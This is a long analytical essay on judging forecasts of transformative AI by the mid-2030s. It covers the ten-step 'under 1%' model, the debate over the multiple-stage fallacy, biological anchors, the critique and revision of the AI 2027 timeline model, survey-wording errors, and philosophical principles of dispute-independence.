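A forecaster's ties to a community matter less if outsiders can inspect the forecast's assumptions and replace the ones they doubt. An assumption is explicit if its author states it precisely enough for someone else to change it and rerun the forecast. It is checkable if observations made before the forecast date could count against it.

A method's assumptions can be explicit without being checkable. Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 is explicit, and anyone can replace it with 1/1000 and recompute the answer. But it describes the chance that AI research would succeed in its first year, and later events provide little evidence about that. Seventy years without AGI favor 1/1000 over 1/300 by only about 1.15 to 1. By contrast, the assumption that AI time horizons double every seven months is both explicit and checkable, because METR's next measurements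 could contradict it.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is one of the lowest published forecasts and one of the most explicit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest and used the contest's demanding milestone, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They divided the path to that milestone into ten steps and estimated each step's probability of success by 2043 if all the earlier steps succeeded.

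| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
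| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Because the numbers are explicit, a reader can see what produces the 0.4 percent. The first five steps alone bring the probability down to 1.1 percent, so it would be very low even without wars, pandemics or regulation. Treating the $25 step as certain raises the final figure to only 2.5 percent. Ten steps at 80 percent each would give about 11 percent, so reaching ten percent requires an average of nearly 80 percent per step.

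The forecast's milestone is much harder to reach than a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so the forecast does not directly address the ten percent claim. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders says he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities to AI as smart as people, or to AI that more than doubled world output. Still, the easier milestone would have to be 25 times as likely as the harder one to have a ten percent chance by 2043, and the ten percent claim concerns a date several years earlier.

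### How long chains go wrong

Multiplying the ten numbers is valid if each is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps happened, but small errors in the same direction accumulate. If the right figure for each of the ten steps is 80 percent and a cautious forecaster says 70, the product drops from 11 percent to 3 percent.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* argues that such errors tend to run in one direction. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance and arrived at about 2 percent. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

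Yudkowsky gives three reasons why people underestimate an event's probability when they divide it into stages. They find it hard to imagine how much they would revise their views if the early stages succeeded, so they set the later probabilities too low. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 100 percent, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

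Yudkowsky's evidence doesn't justify the name "fallacy". Silver's forecast is a single case, chosen after it had started to look wrong. In a discussion on Jeff Kaufman's Facebook page, someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used chains of multiplied probabilities all the time. Kaufman, whose own estimate Yudkowsky had criticized, questioned the label in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). According to a passage quoted in the Forum discussion, businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and this works better than guessing the total. But those businesses can compare each step with thousands of past customers, and nobody has such data for inventing AGI.

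Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the more specific objections, calling the ten-step estimate unnecessarily conjunctive. He compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, when the right answer is 50 percent, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and smarter AI can work with worse robots.

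Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional. He and Allyn-Feuer would have put the probability of the growth in chip production far below 46 percent if they had not already assumed cheap AGI algorithms. They had also averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs. He thought their uncertainty made the product small, and that Christiano was the one taking a confident position.

Christiano answered that conditional probabilities don't solve the problem if the steps aren't necessary. A war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build by 2043, but not impossible. Sanders agreed, and explained that the 70 percent was the chance that war would not delay AGI past 2043. But then war is only one influence on the date, and a balanced list would also include influences that could bring it forward. Another commenter suggested that a conflict between great powers might do so, which the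 ten steps don't account for, and put the chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely at perhaps 20 percent.

This objection about compensation and one-sided lists is stronger than the general charge of a fallacy because it identifies which steps to change, but it doesn't show how much higher the result should be. Epoch AI's review of forecasts describes a related weakness in the model of brain simulation. The model treats brain scanning and neuroscientific understanding as arriving independently, even though progress in scanning would speed up understanding.

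Christiano also could not tell exactly what several of the events were, so he declined to give a full set when Sanders asked for his own ten probabilities. For instance, whether the available robots are good enough depends on how capable the AI controlling them is. A probability assigned to a vague event is not an explicit assumption in the sense defined above, because another person cannot sensibly replace it with their own.

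In their exchange, Christiano and Sanders did find an assumption that existing evidence could test. The $25 step relies on an estimate that matching the brain takes about a million arithmetic operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, a connection between neurons. Christiano objected that, on such figures, matching human vision should have taken millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet machines already matched people on many visual tasks. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat. Cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the $25 step, which would raise the final probability to between 0.6 and 0.9 percent. By the end, the two agreed that they differed most over how much AI would speed up its own development, which isn't one of the ten steps.

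### Biological anchors and the limits of checking

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model has inputs as explicit as the ten-step model's but gives a much higher probability. As Epoch AI describes it, the model estimates the computation needed for training from several biological anchors, including the computation a human brain does over a lifetime and the computation evolution did to produce the brain. The estimates run from about 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor.

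Cotra assigned a weight to each anchor and forecast the efficiency of algorithms, the price of computing and developers' willingness to pay for it. Anyone can change these inputs, as the combination with the superforecasters' lower figures showed. Cotra changed them herself, and her median moved from about 2052 to 2040 within two years, partly because she set less demanding requirements for a transformative system.

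The weights matter a lot because the requirements span 28 powers of ten. If the effective computing a developer could afford grew tenfold every two years, getting from the lowest requirement to the highest would take 56 years. Someone who knew the growth rate perfectly could therefore still be wrong about the date by decades.

Forecasters can check the growth rates against data, but they can barely check the amount of computing that transformative AI is assumed to require. Companies have trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations without transforming the world, which counts against the very lowest figures. The highest figures look less plausible as AI achieves more with far less computing. Judging how much less plausible requires knowing how close today's systems are to transformative AI, which the model was supposed to help estimate.

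The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports a check on the inputs to Davidson's model, which came after Cotra's and sets the computing requirement in the same way. With Davidson's chosen inputs, the model gave AGI in 2040, but training compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected. Using the newer figures moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is a large correction, but it does not test the computing requirement itself.

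The AI Futures Project also says that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record. That is generous, because the only one of the early examples it names whose date has passed was wrong. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and by 1999 he had already moved the date to 2040.

### The equations behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a timelines model and published code. The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, roughly an AI that does a researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its simpler version starts from METR's 80 percent time horizon, about 15 minutes in spring 2025, and projects when that horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland set this threshold at ten years of human work and his coauthor Nikola set it at a month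 and a half.

Each of them gave roughly 40 percent of the probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. The published description gave no equation, so titotal, a computational physicist, worked one out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). After *n* doublings, the time elapsed is

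4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

However large *n* becomes, this never reaches 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by about the beginning of 2029. That date does not depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon needed for a superhuman coder. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median was 2035. The date of the infinite horizon does depend on the 10 percent, and at 5 percent it would be 90 months away instead of 45. Yet the original model used exactly 10 percent in every simulation.

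The code revealed other problems:

- The curve labeled "exponential" also sped up, because the code added the help that AI would give to AI research. Running that calculation backward implied that progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Nikola's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.
- The forecasters' preferred version included a curve fitted to scores on the RE-Bench research problems. The simulation did not use the fitted dates. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment, and Lifland's 80 percent range extended to January 2031, four years past the end of the fitted one.
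- A graph that circulated as the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from any version of the model.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. They matched the past almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. Six such stories about the data produced dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

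Measurements since then can narrow these possibilities somewhat. The table compares the 80 percent horizon that METR published in May 2026 with three simple curves that start at 15 minutes in April 2025 and leave out any extra speedup from AI doing AI research.

| Curve | May 2026 | End of 2026 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months (the 2019–2025 average) | 0.9 hours | 2 hours | 9 hours |
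| Doubling every 3.5 months (the pace of 2024–2025) | 3.3 hours | 16 hours | 310 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 2.4 hours | 16 hours | 9,900 hours |
| Measured | 3.1 hours | | |

The seven-month average was clearly too slow. The other two curves were both close in May 2026 and predict the same figure for the end of that year, but by April 2028 one predicts about two months of full-time work and the other five years. An assumption that is checkable in principle can therefore go unchecked until shortly before the date that matters.

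### The reply and the revision

In a joint reply, Lifland and his coauthor Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's points and awarded him $500. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. Lifland also granted that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he did not accept that a model should leave out an important influence because nobody has measured it, and he considered theirs the least bad model available. He added that the model's other assumptions would give a chance above 10 percent of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, even for someone very confident that growth was not inherently superexponential.

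*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model's curves should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. Lifland is right that omitting an influence amounts to assuming it has no effect, which can be a worse guess than a rough estimate. This argument supports including some acceleration, but it doesn't support a particular curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date, so it was reasonable for titotal to demand evidence for that curve.

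The *AI Futures Model* replaced the old model in December 2025. With median inputs and superexponential growth, the old one had given a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one gave December 2031, and the AI Futures Project broke the five-year difference down as follows:

- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model had ignored the fact that software improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how quickly AI's help would grow.
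- About one year came from new estimates of various inputs. Time horizons that had grown more slowly than predicted accounted for 0.6 of it.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from recognizing that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor.

Most of the change therefore came from correcting and extending the model rather than from new evidence about AI. People could find these errors only because the model was written out explicitly. A forecaster who made the same mistake about diminishing returns in her head would have given the same early date, and nobody could have traced the date to that mistake.

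Publishing the code does not ensure that readers will find the errors. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its writer looked through the code before titotal's critique appeared and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. He still missed many of the problems that titotal found.

### Which inputs have met data

Three months after the revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast back toward earlier dates. New measurements led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Their medians for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers, both moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland.

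Kokotajlo changed a second input at the same time. He reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the 80 percent horizon starts at one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time is constant, reaching three years takes 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces this to 44. The faster pace, which was measured, therefore accounts for 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement, which was based on his impression of the model, accounts for six.

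By mid-2026 the group had concluded that its reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. The new preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the gain in speed doubles every five months and that full automation corresponds to working 20 times as fast as without AI, a gain of 19. If programmers now work twice as fast, a gain of 1, full automation is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, away.

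This method makes the target clearer, but people disagree about today's speedup, which is the starting point. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 times as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. Employees in an Anthropic survey reported an average of 4 times. The wait is 21 months if the starting speedup is 2, 44 months if it is 1.04, and 13 months if it is 4. Someone could in principle measure today's speedup, unlike the computing that evolution did, but the existing measurements leave the date uncertain by more than two years.

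The third step of the ten-step model is getting AGI below $25 an hour, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought would take roughly a hundred-thousandfold improvement in cost, or 78 percent a year for twenty years. Forecasters can check whether costs are improving at that rate by tracking prices for tasks that AI already does. They can't yet check whether a hundred-thousandfold improvement is the right target, because no system does nearly all valuable work and so none has an hourly price for it.

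| Assumption | Model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double every 5.5 months | AI Futures Model | Too slow; revised to 4–4.5 months in early 2026 |
| Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency | Davidson's later model | Both grew faster than assumed |
| AI's current effect on programmers' speed | AI Futures Model, mid-2026 version | Estimates from 1.04 to 4 times |
| Time horizon needed to automate coding | AI Futures Model | No measurement; changed by judgment |
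| Computing needed to train a transformative system | Biological anchors | Only the lowest figures look ruled out |
| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run | Ten-step model | No such system to price |

Most of the inputs that have been tested against data describe how fast something is growing, while most of the untested ones describe how far it still has to grow. The tested inputs in the table were too low, which favors earlier dates, but the error in an estimate of how far is left could easily be larger.

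Forecasters can also choose explicit inputs that lead to an answer they already expect. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of running the 2026 model, based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue, gave nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views. The agreement among the three results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

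This criterion does not consistently favor high or low forecasts. Requiring explicit assumptions would admit Davidson's calculation and the ten-step model, at least once someone defined the model's steps more carefully. It would exclude the survey of AI researchers that supplies the 20 percent in Karnofsky's table, because respondents give dates without stating what they assumed. Also requiring every assumption to be checkable would exclude all the models discussed here, since each depends on at least one number that nobody can test in time.

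The criterion is more useful when applied to individual inputs. A reader can then accept the measured doubling time, try several values for the required horizon, and see whether the probability by the mid-2030s stays above ten percent. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions regularly vary the main assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes. So far, one physicist working in his spare time has done the most thorough outside examination of the *AI 2027* model.

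## Transparent reasoning

A forecaster's reasoning is transparent if a reader can see how they reached their conclusion, how confident they are in each part of it, and what would change their mind. Listing the inputs is not enough, because a list does not explain why the forecaster chose them.

Muehlhauser set out this standard in *Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 essay for Open Philanthropy. He starts from the reader's need to know how far an analysis should change their view. Scientific papers often leave out information the reader needs to decide this, such as how sure the researchers are of each claim. Muehlhauser advises authors to say early on which considerations matter most, and to state their confidence in each major claim and what supports it. The support can be weak, such as a vague impression from conversations or a source the author no longer remembers. He recommends phrases that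 would rarely appear in a journal, such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)".

A forecast can meet this standard without any model. Muehlhauser gave his own 70 percent confidence interval of 10 to 120 years for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and called it unstable and uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 percent chance that AGI will spread through society in less than three years, and a 50 percent chance of less than ten. It explains that the spread could be fast if AI becomes extremely good at organizing it, and slow if regulation gets in the way. Readers can see what kind of judgment these forecasts are, although they can't rerun them with different inputs.

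The reasoning behind a model can be unclear even when the model is fully specified. The published code of the *AI 2027* model contained every input, but it took an outsider to notice that some of the dates came from the forecasters' judgment rather than the curve they had fitted.

A forecaster's stated reasons may also not be the ones that produced the forecast. Muehlhauser published probabilities that various animals are conscious, with a table rating the animals on four factors. He explained that he had chosen the probabilities by intuition, then thought about what seemed to be influencing him, and filled in the table last. Without that explanation, most readers would have assumed that he calculated the probabilities from the table.

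Muehlhauser's essay cites Karnofsky's 2016 estimate as an example of good practice because Karnofsky stated his confidence and admitted that his view rested on undocumented conversations. Muehlhauser writes that when an author can't give the reasons, it is most transparent to say so. That is true, and the admission tells readers how much is missing, but they still can't see how the conversations led to 10 percent rather than 5.

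### The step after Karnofsky's table

Karnofsky documented his 2021 forecast much better. He linked the rows of his table to technical reports and based his final probabilities on the reports as a whole, but he did not say how much weight he gave each one.

Simon and Vasco noticed the gap in their 2022 red-teaming exercise (a search for flaws in someone else's work), *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. They found that Karnofsky had summarized the numerical forecasts accurately, but recommended that he state the weight of each source, in words if not in numbers. They also tried to reconstruct the missing step. On their reading, the survey of AI researchers gave a 25 percent chance by 2036, biological anchors gave 18 percent and the base-rate report gave 8 percent. They fitted a curve to each forecast and combined the curves in several ways, two of which are shown here.

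| Way of combining the three forecasts | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Treating the curves as independent measurements of one date | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| Karnofsky's own conclusion | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

The same three sources can give a result above or below ten percent, depending on how they are combined. The weighted average gave biological anchors 65 percent of the weight, the survey 30 percent and base rates 5 percent. Changing the weights would not easily bring that average below ten percent, because the base-rate report would need about five sixths of the total. The choice of formula matters more. Treating the curves as independent measurements produces a combined curve narrower than any of the three, which leaves little probability for early dates. Averaging is easier to defend here because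 the sources are not independent, but Karnofsky's readers had to work that out for themselves.

Simon and Vasco concluded that his probabilities were reasonable given the reports. His 50 percent for 2060 was higher than the 11 to 42 percent their curves gave for that year, but they had fitted the curves only to the figures for 2036 and 2100.

The table also leaves out some of the uncertainty in the reports. Cotra had written that probabilities from about 2 to 45 percent by 2036 might be defensible. Karnofsky's row for her model lists only "more than 10%", so a reader of the table would not learn that Cotra thought a probability well below 10 percent might be defensible.

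### Votes reported as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 percent probability. The figure was actually a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario. An outside reader caught the mistake in November 2025 by checking the claim against the full question, which the institute printed later in the same report.

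To see what the 23 percent could mean, let *p* be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists she expects to choose that scenario if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect overall is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose one respondent gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance. She expects 95 percent of the panel to recognize it if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if it doesn't, so she answers 23 percent. Another respondent who gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance, but expects only half the panel to recognize it and 5 percent to choose it otherwise, should also answer 23 percent. The survey did not ask respondents for these two expected shares, so nobody can work out the probability of rapid progress from the answer.

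The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored answers by their squared error, which rewards stating the average. If it had used the absolute error, the best answer would have been the median, and these two forecasters should have said 15 and 5 percent. Probably few panelists worked this out partway through a long survey in which the question and its scenarios filled more than three pages. One superforecaster who took part later said he had misread the question.

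The institute had confused the versions as well. A footnote in its report paraphrased the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, so the question, the footnote and the main text described three different quantities. The institute's corrected wording is accurate, but readers still can't tell from it what each respondent meant.

The institute asked about votes so that it could score the answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a related technique called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments.

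Karger and colleagues worded the question more clearly in a survey that began a month before the criticism, asking for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0 percent on average and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent. The respondents were different, so the gap between these figures and 23 percent does not measure the effect of the wording. A chart caption still describes the answers as the likelihood that a scenario most closely matches the real world, which is accurate only if the panel would judge correctly.

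The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the panel's eighth wave also defines AGI inconsistently. A footnote defines it as beating the top human performance, a higher bar than the 90th-percentile professional in the main text.

Readers could find these problems because the institute published its questions. They can also check Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), which complains that the panel's full fifth-wave report differs greatly from the summary. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people read a survey about AI matching them, but anyone can compare the full report with the summary.

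*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet led to the 2012 study's finding that experts and non-experts predict similar dates for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The finding is therefore not evidence that expertise makes no difference.

### Accuracy without an argument

Some methods produce a probability without a single line of reasoning behind it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. One trader may have read every technical report while another follows a hunch, and neither has to explain their trades. A panel's median forecast also doesn't show the members' reasons, even if every member has written some down.

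These methods can still be accurate, and their accuracy can be tested without knowing anyone's reasons. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much more accurate than typical individual ones. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu studied how to identify skilled forecasters in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, using two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. They describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, so accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Someone choosing whom to trust on such questions may learn more from past scores than from well-written explanations.

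Leaving out the reasons for a forecast is a bigger problem for transformative AI because nobody has a track record on that question. Take a contract that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives within ten years. If traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest, those who give this a 10 percent chance would value the contract at only about 7 cents. A reader who sees only the price can't tell a 7 percent forecast from a 10 percent forecast with a discount for waiting.

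Medians raise a different difficulty. Suppose that three panelists each estimate the chance of AGI by the mid-2030s and the chance that AGI, if it arrives, quickly transforms the world. (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity only AGI can cause the transformation.)

| Panelist | AGI arrives | It transforms the world, if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
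| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

The panel's median for the final probability is 9 percent, but a reader who multiplies its medians for the two parts gets 25 percent. Reporting either the final median or the two part medians would hide the fact that two of the three panelists are below 10 percent for opposite reasons.

An organization can at least be open about its procedure. Karger and colleagues took the median of each percentile separately because they considered this more accurate for combining forecasts, and used another method to show how much people disagreed. They contacted respondents whose answers looked inconsistent and published the results before and after the changes. They also showed that reweighting the economists to match the people invited lowered the group's forecast of 2050 growth in the rapid scenario from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. These disclosures let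 readers see how the answers were combined to produce 3.5 percent, though not why an economist expected that figure.

### Judging how each side answers the other

Full transparency helps only readers who can follow the reasoning. Goldman calls statements that novices cannot check esoteric, and those they can check exoteric. A claim about how much computation it takes to imitate a synapse is esoteric for most people. When experts disagree, novices can rarely judge the arguments themselves, because the dispute is about the points they can't check.

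A novice who can't assess two experts' arguments directly can still judge how each answers the other, which Goldman calls indirect justification. If one expert always has a rebuttal and her opponent never does, the novice can infer that she probably knows more about the subject and that her conclusion is therefore more likely to be true.

Both inferences can fail because a well-coached speaker can seem to know more than she does. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanor is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as in adversarial courts. People who argue about AI timelines for a living get far more practice at answering objections than an economist who gives one low number in a survey, but the economist may know just as much about growth.

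Indirect justification also assumes that both experts are trying to win. Karnofsky says the people with the best counterarguments might find the subject too silly to engage with, in which case their silence would not be evidence that they had no answer. A novice who counts unanswered points will also penalize anyone who concedes one, although a forecaster who admits an error and agrees to fix it has given better evidence of honesty than one who always has a reply.

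Even a frank exchange may not expose the main source of a disagreement. In a written dialogue also titled *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their forecasts. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would come before companies exhausted a temporary surge in computing power, while Cotra thought it would more likely come afterward. According to the dialogue's summary, the disagreements identified between Cotra and Kokotajlo explained some, but not most, of the difference in their timelines.

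### Admission or closer scrutiny

Requiring transparent reasoning before counting a method as credible would exclude prediction markets, most surveys, and Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, where the ten percent claim began. It would also give forecasters a reason to write up arguments that had played little part in their thinking, and readers could seldom tell when they had done so.

Full transparency would also take a lot of work. Muehlhauser's example of extreme transparency is a review with 125 endnotes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he thinks most analysts shouldn't go to such lengths. Open Philanthropy decided that explaining almost all of its thinking was not an appropriate goal, though it considered this appropriate for GiveWell, which exists to make recommendations to the public.

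In American courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert, and the jury decides how much to believe her. A strict admission rule combines these two decisions. Goldman notes that since 1993 the Supreme Court has recommended four criteria for judging scientific testimony, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself.

A similar division for timeline forecasts would keep the entry requirement small. A forecaster would have to publish the event, the date and the exact question, or the calculation if there was one. Without these, readers can't tell whether a probability refers to transformative AI by the mid-2030s, which is a reason to exclude it whether it is 3 percent or 30 percent.

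Everything beyond this minimum affects how much weight a forecast deserves. An opaque method needs another basis for trust, usually a good record on similar questions, and that basis is weak for transformative AI. A transparent method gets no automatic credit, because its visible steps may be bad. But readers should be careful about marking it down for errors they could find only because it was open. The panel's 23 percent looks worse than a figure from a survey that never released its questions, but those questions could be just as confused.

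## When excluding a method is principled and when it is circular

Requiring forecasters to publish their question and date removes very few low forecasts. Davidson's base-rate report and the 2022 tournament both meet that requirement easily. Anyone who defends the strict reading of the ten percent claim needs further grounds for excluding them, and a critic may suspect that the real ground is the low number. Spelled out, the charge of circularity has five steps:

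1. The claim is that every credible method gives transformative AI at least a ten percent chance by the mid-2030s.
2. A critic produces a method that gives less.
3. A defender replies that the method is not credible.
4. The defender's reason is that the method's answer is too low.
5. The same reply would work against any other low forecast, so no forecast could ever refute the claim.

If step 4 is accurate, the claim amounts to "every method that gives at least ten percent gives at least ten percent", which is true no matter how much progress AI research has made.

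The pooled reading has the same problem. Suppose four methods give 2, 5, 11 and 18 percent, which average 9 percent. Discarding the two low ones raises the average to 14.5 percent, and if we count only methods that give at least 10 percent, the average can never fall below 10. A skeptic could do the same in reverse by claiming that no credible method gives more than 10 percent and dismissing every higher forecast as hype.

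Few defenders would agree that step 4 describes what they do. They justify excluding a method by citing its poor record or evidence it leaves out. A reader then has to work out whether that reason would exclude the method even if nobody knew what it forecast.

### How the choice of criterion can hide the answer

Excluding a method for its answer alone is circular unless something other than the claim shows that the answer is wrong.

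A criterion chosen by someone who already knows the methods' answers is harder to assess, because it may sound reasonable. Suppose someone defending a higher answer wants to exclude two methods that give low ones, and can choose among four criteria unrelated to accuracy. If each criterion independently rejects each method with probability one half, any one criterion has a 25 percent chance of rejecting both. The chance that at least one of the four does so is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent, so the defender will usually find a reasonable-sounding criterion that excludes both methods.

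Fixing a criterion beforehand and applying it to every method prevents people from choosing one that suits the forecast they prefer. Nobody can fully do this for AI timelines now, because the main forecasts are already public. The nearest substitute is a criterion written for another purpose. Goldman published his five kinds of evidence in 2001, fifteen years before Karnofsky's first estimate, so he cannot have picked them to favor either side. People applying them must still decide which past questions make up a track record and how bad a record has to be to exclude a method.

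### Judging a forecaster without using the disputed forecast

Philosophers who study disagreement have a principle meant to rule out circular dismissals. David Christensen calls it Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, and others call it dispute-independence. Under this principle, when you judge how reliable someone's opinion on a question is, in order to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own opinion. Otherwise you could dismiss anyone, even a roomful of experts, by reasoning that they must be mistaken because your view is true.

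In Christensen's standard example, two friends at a restaurant each work out their share of the bill in their heads, with a 20 percent tip. One gets $43 and the other $45. When they have checked past disagreements with a calculator, each has been right equally often. The first friend should be much less confident in $43, even if she did the sum correctly. She can't reply that the answer is $43, so her friend must have made a mistake.

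The principle does allow her to use facts about how each of them reached an answer. Suppose she checked her answer several times on paper and with a reliable calculator, and her friend appears to have done the same. Two people who both did this would almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened; perhaps one of them is joking or did not really check. She can rule out most of these explanations for herself but not for her friend, so she may stay confident. As Christensen points out, she could have reasoned this way before the bill arrived, so she is not relying on $43 being correct.

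One way to examine a reason for discounting a timeline forecast is to ask whether someone could have stated it before seeing the forecast's number. The objection "This formula uses no information about what current AI systems can do" passes this test. "This formula misses how close we are to transformative AI" fails because it assumes an answer to the question the forecasters disagree about.

Christensen's later paper *Formulating Independence* suggests treating one's own judgment as the reading of an instrument. For example, a woman draws a logical conclusion and is 99 percent confident in it, then learns that she has been given a drug that makes 30 percent of such confident conclusions wrong. She should lower her confidence to about 70 percent, even if her logic was flawless, because that is how often such conclusions are right under the drug. A forecaster of transformative AI can likewise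 ask how often judgments like hers are right, but she has no comparable past judgments from which to work out the percentage.

Following the principle doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Christensen discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly in which two people give probabilities of 70 and 90 percent when their shared evidence supports only 20. If they compromise on 80 percent, each has taken the other's opinion into account, but both are still badly wrong. The average of a fairly chosen set of timeline methods could be wrong in the same way.

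### Becoming the better judge without any evidence

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga uses a horse race to illustrate a strange consequence of ignoring dispute-independence. Two friends who have always considered themselves equally good judges watch a race between horses A and B. One becomes confident that A won, and the other that B did.

Suppose the first friend decides that when they disagree, she is 70 percent likely to be right. They watch many more races without learning the results, and she gives herself the same 70 percent each time they disagree. After twenty disagreements, she expects to have been right in about fourteen. If she treats the races as independent, she should be about 95 percent sure that she was right in more than half. She has become confident that she is the better judge just by comparing her opinions with her friend's. Elga calls this bootstrapping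 and considers it absurd, even if she really is the better judge. Her friend could use the same reasoning on the same twenty races to reach the opposite conclusion.

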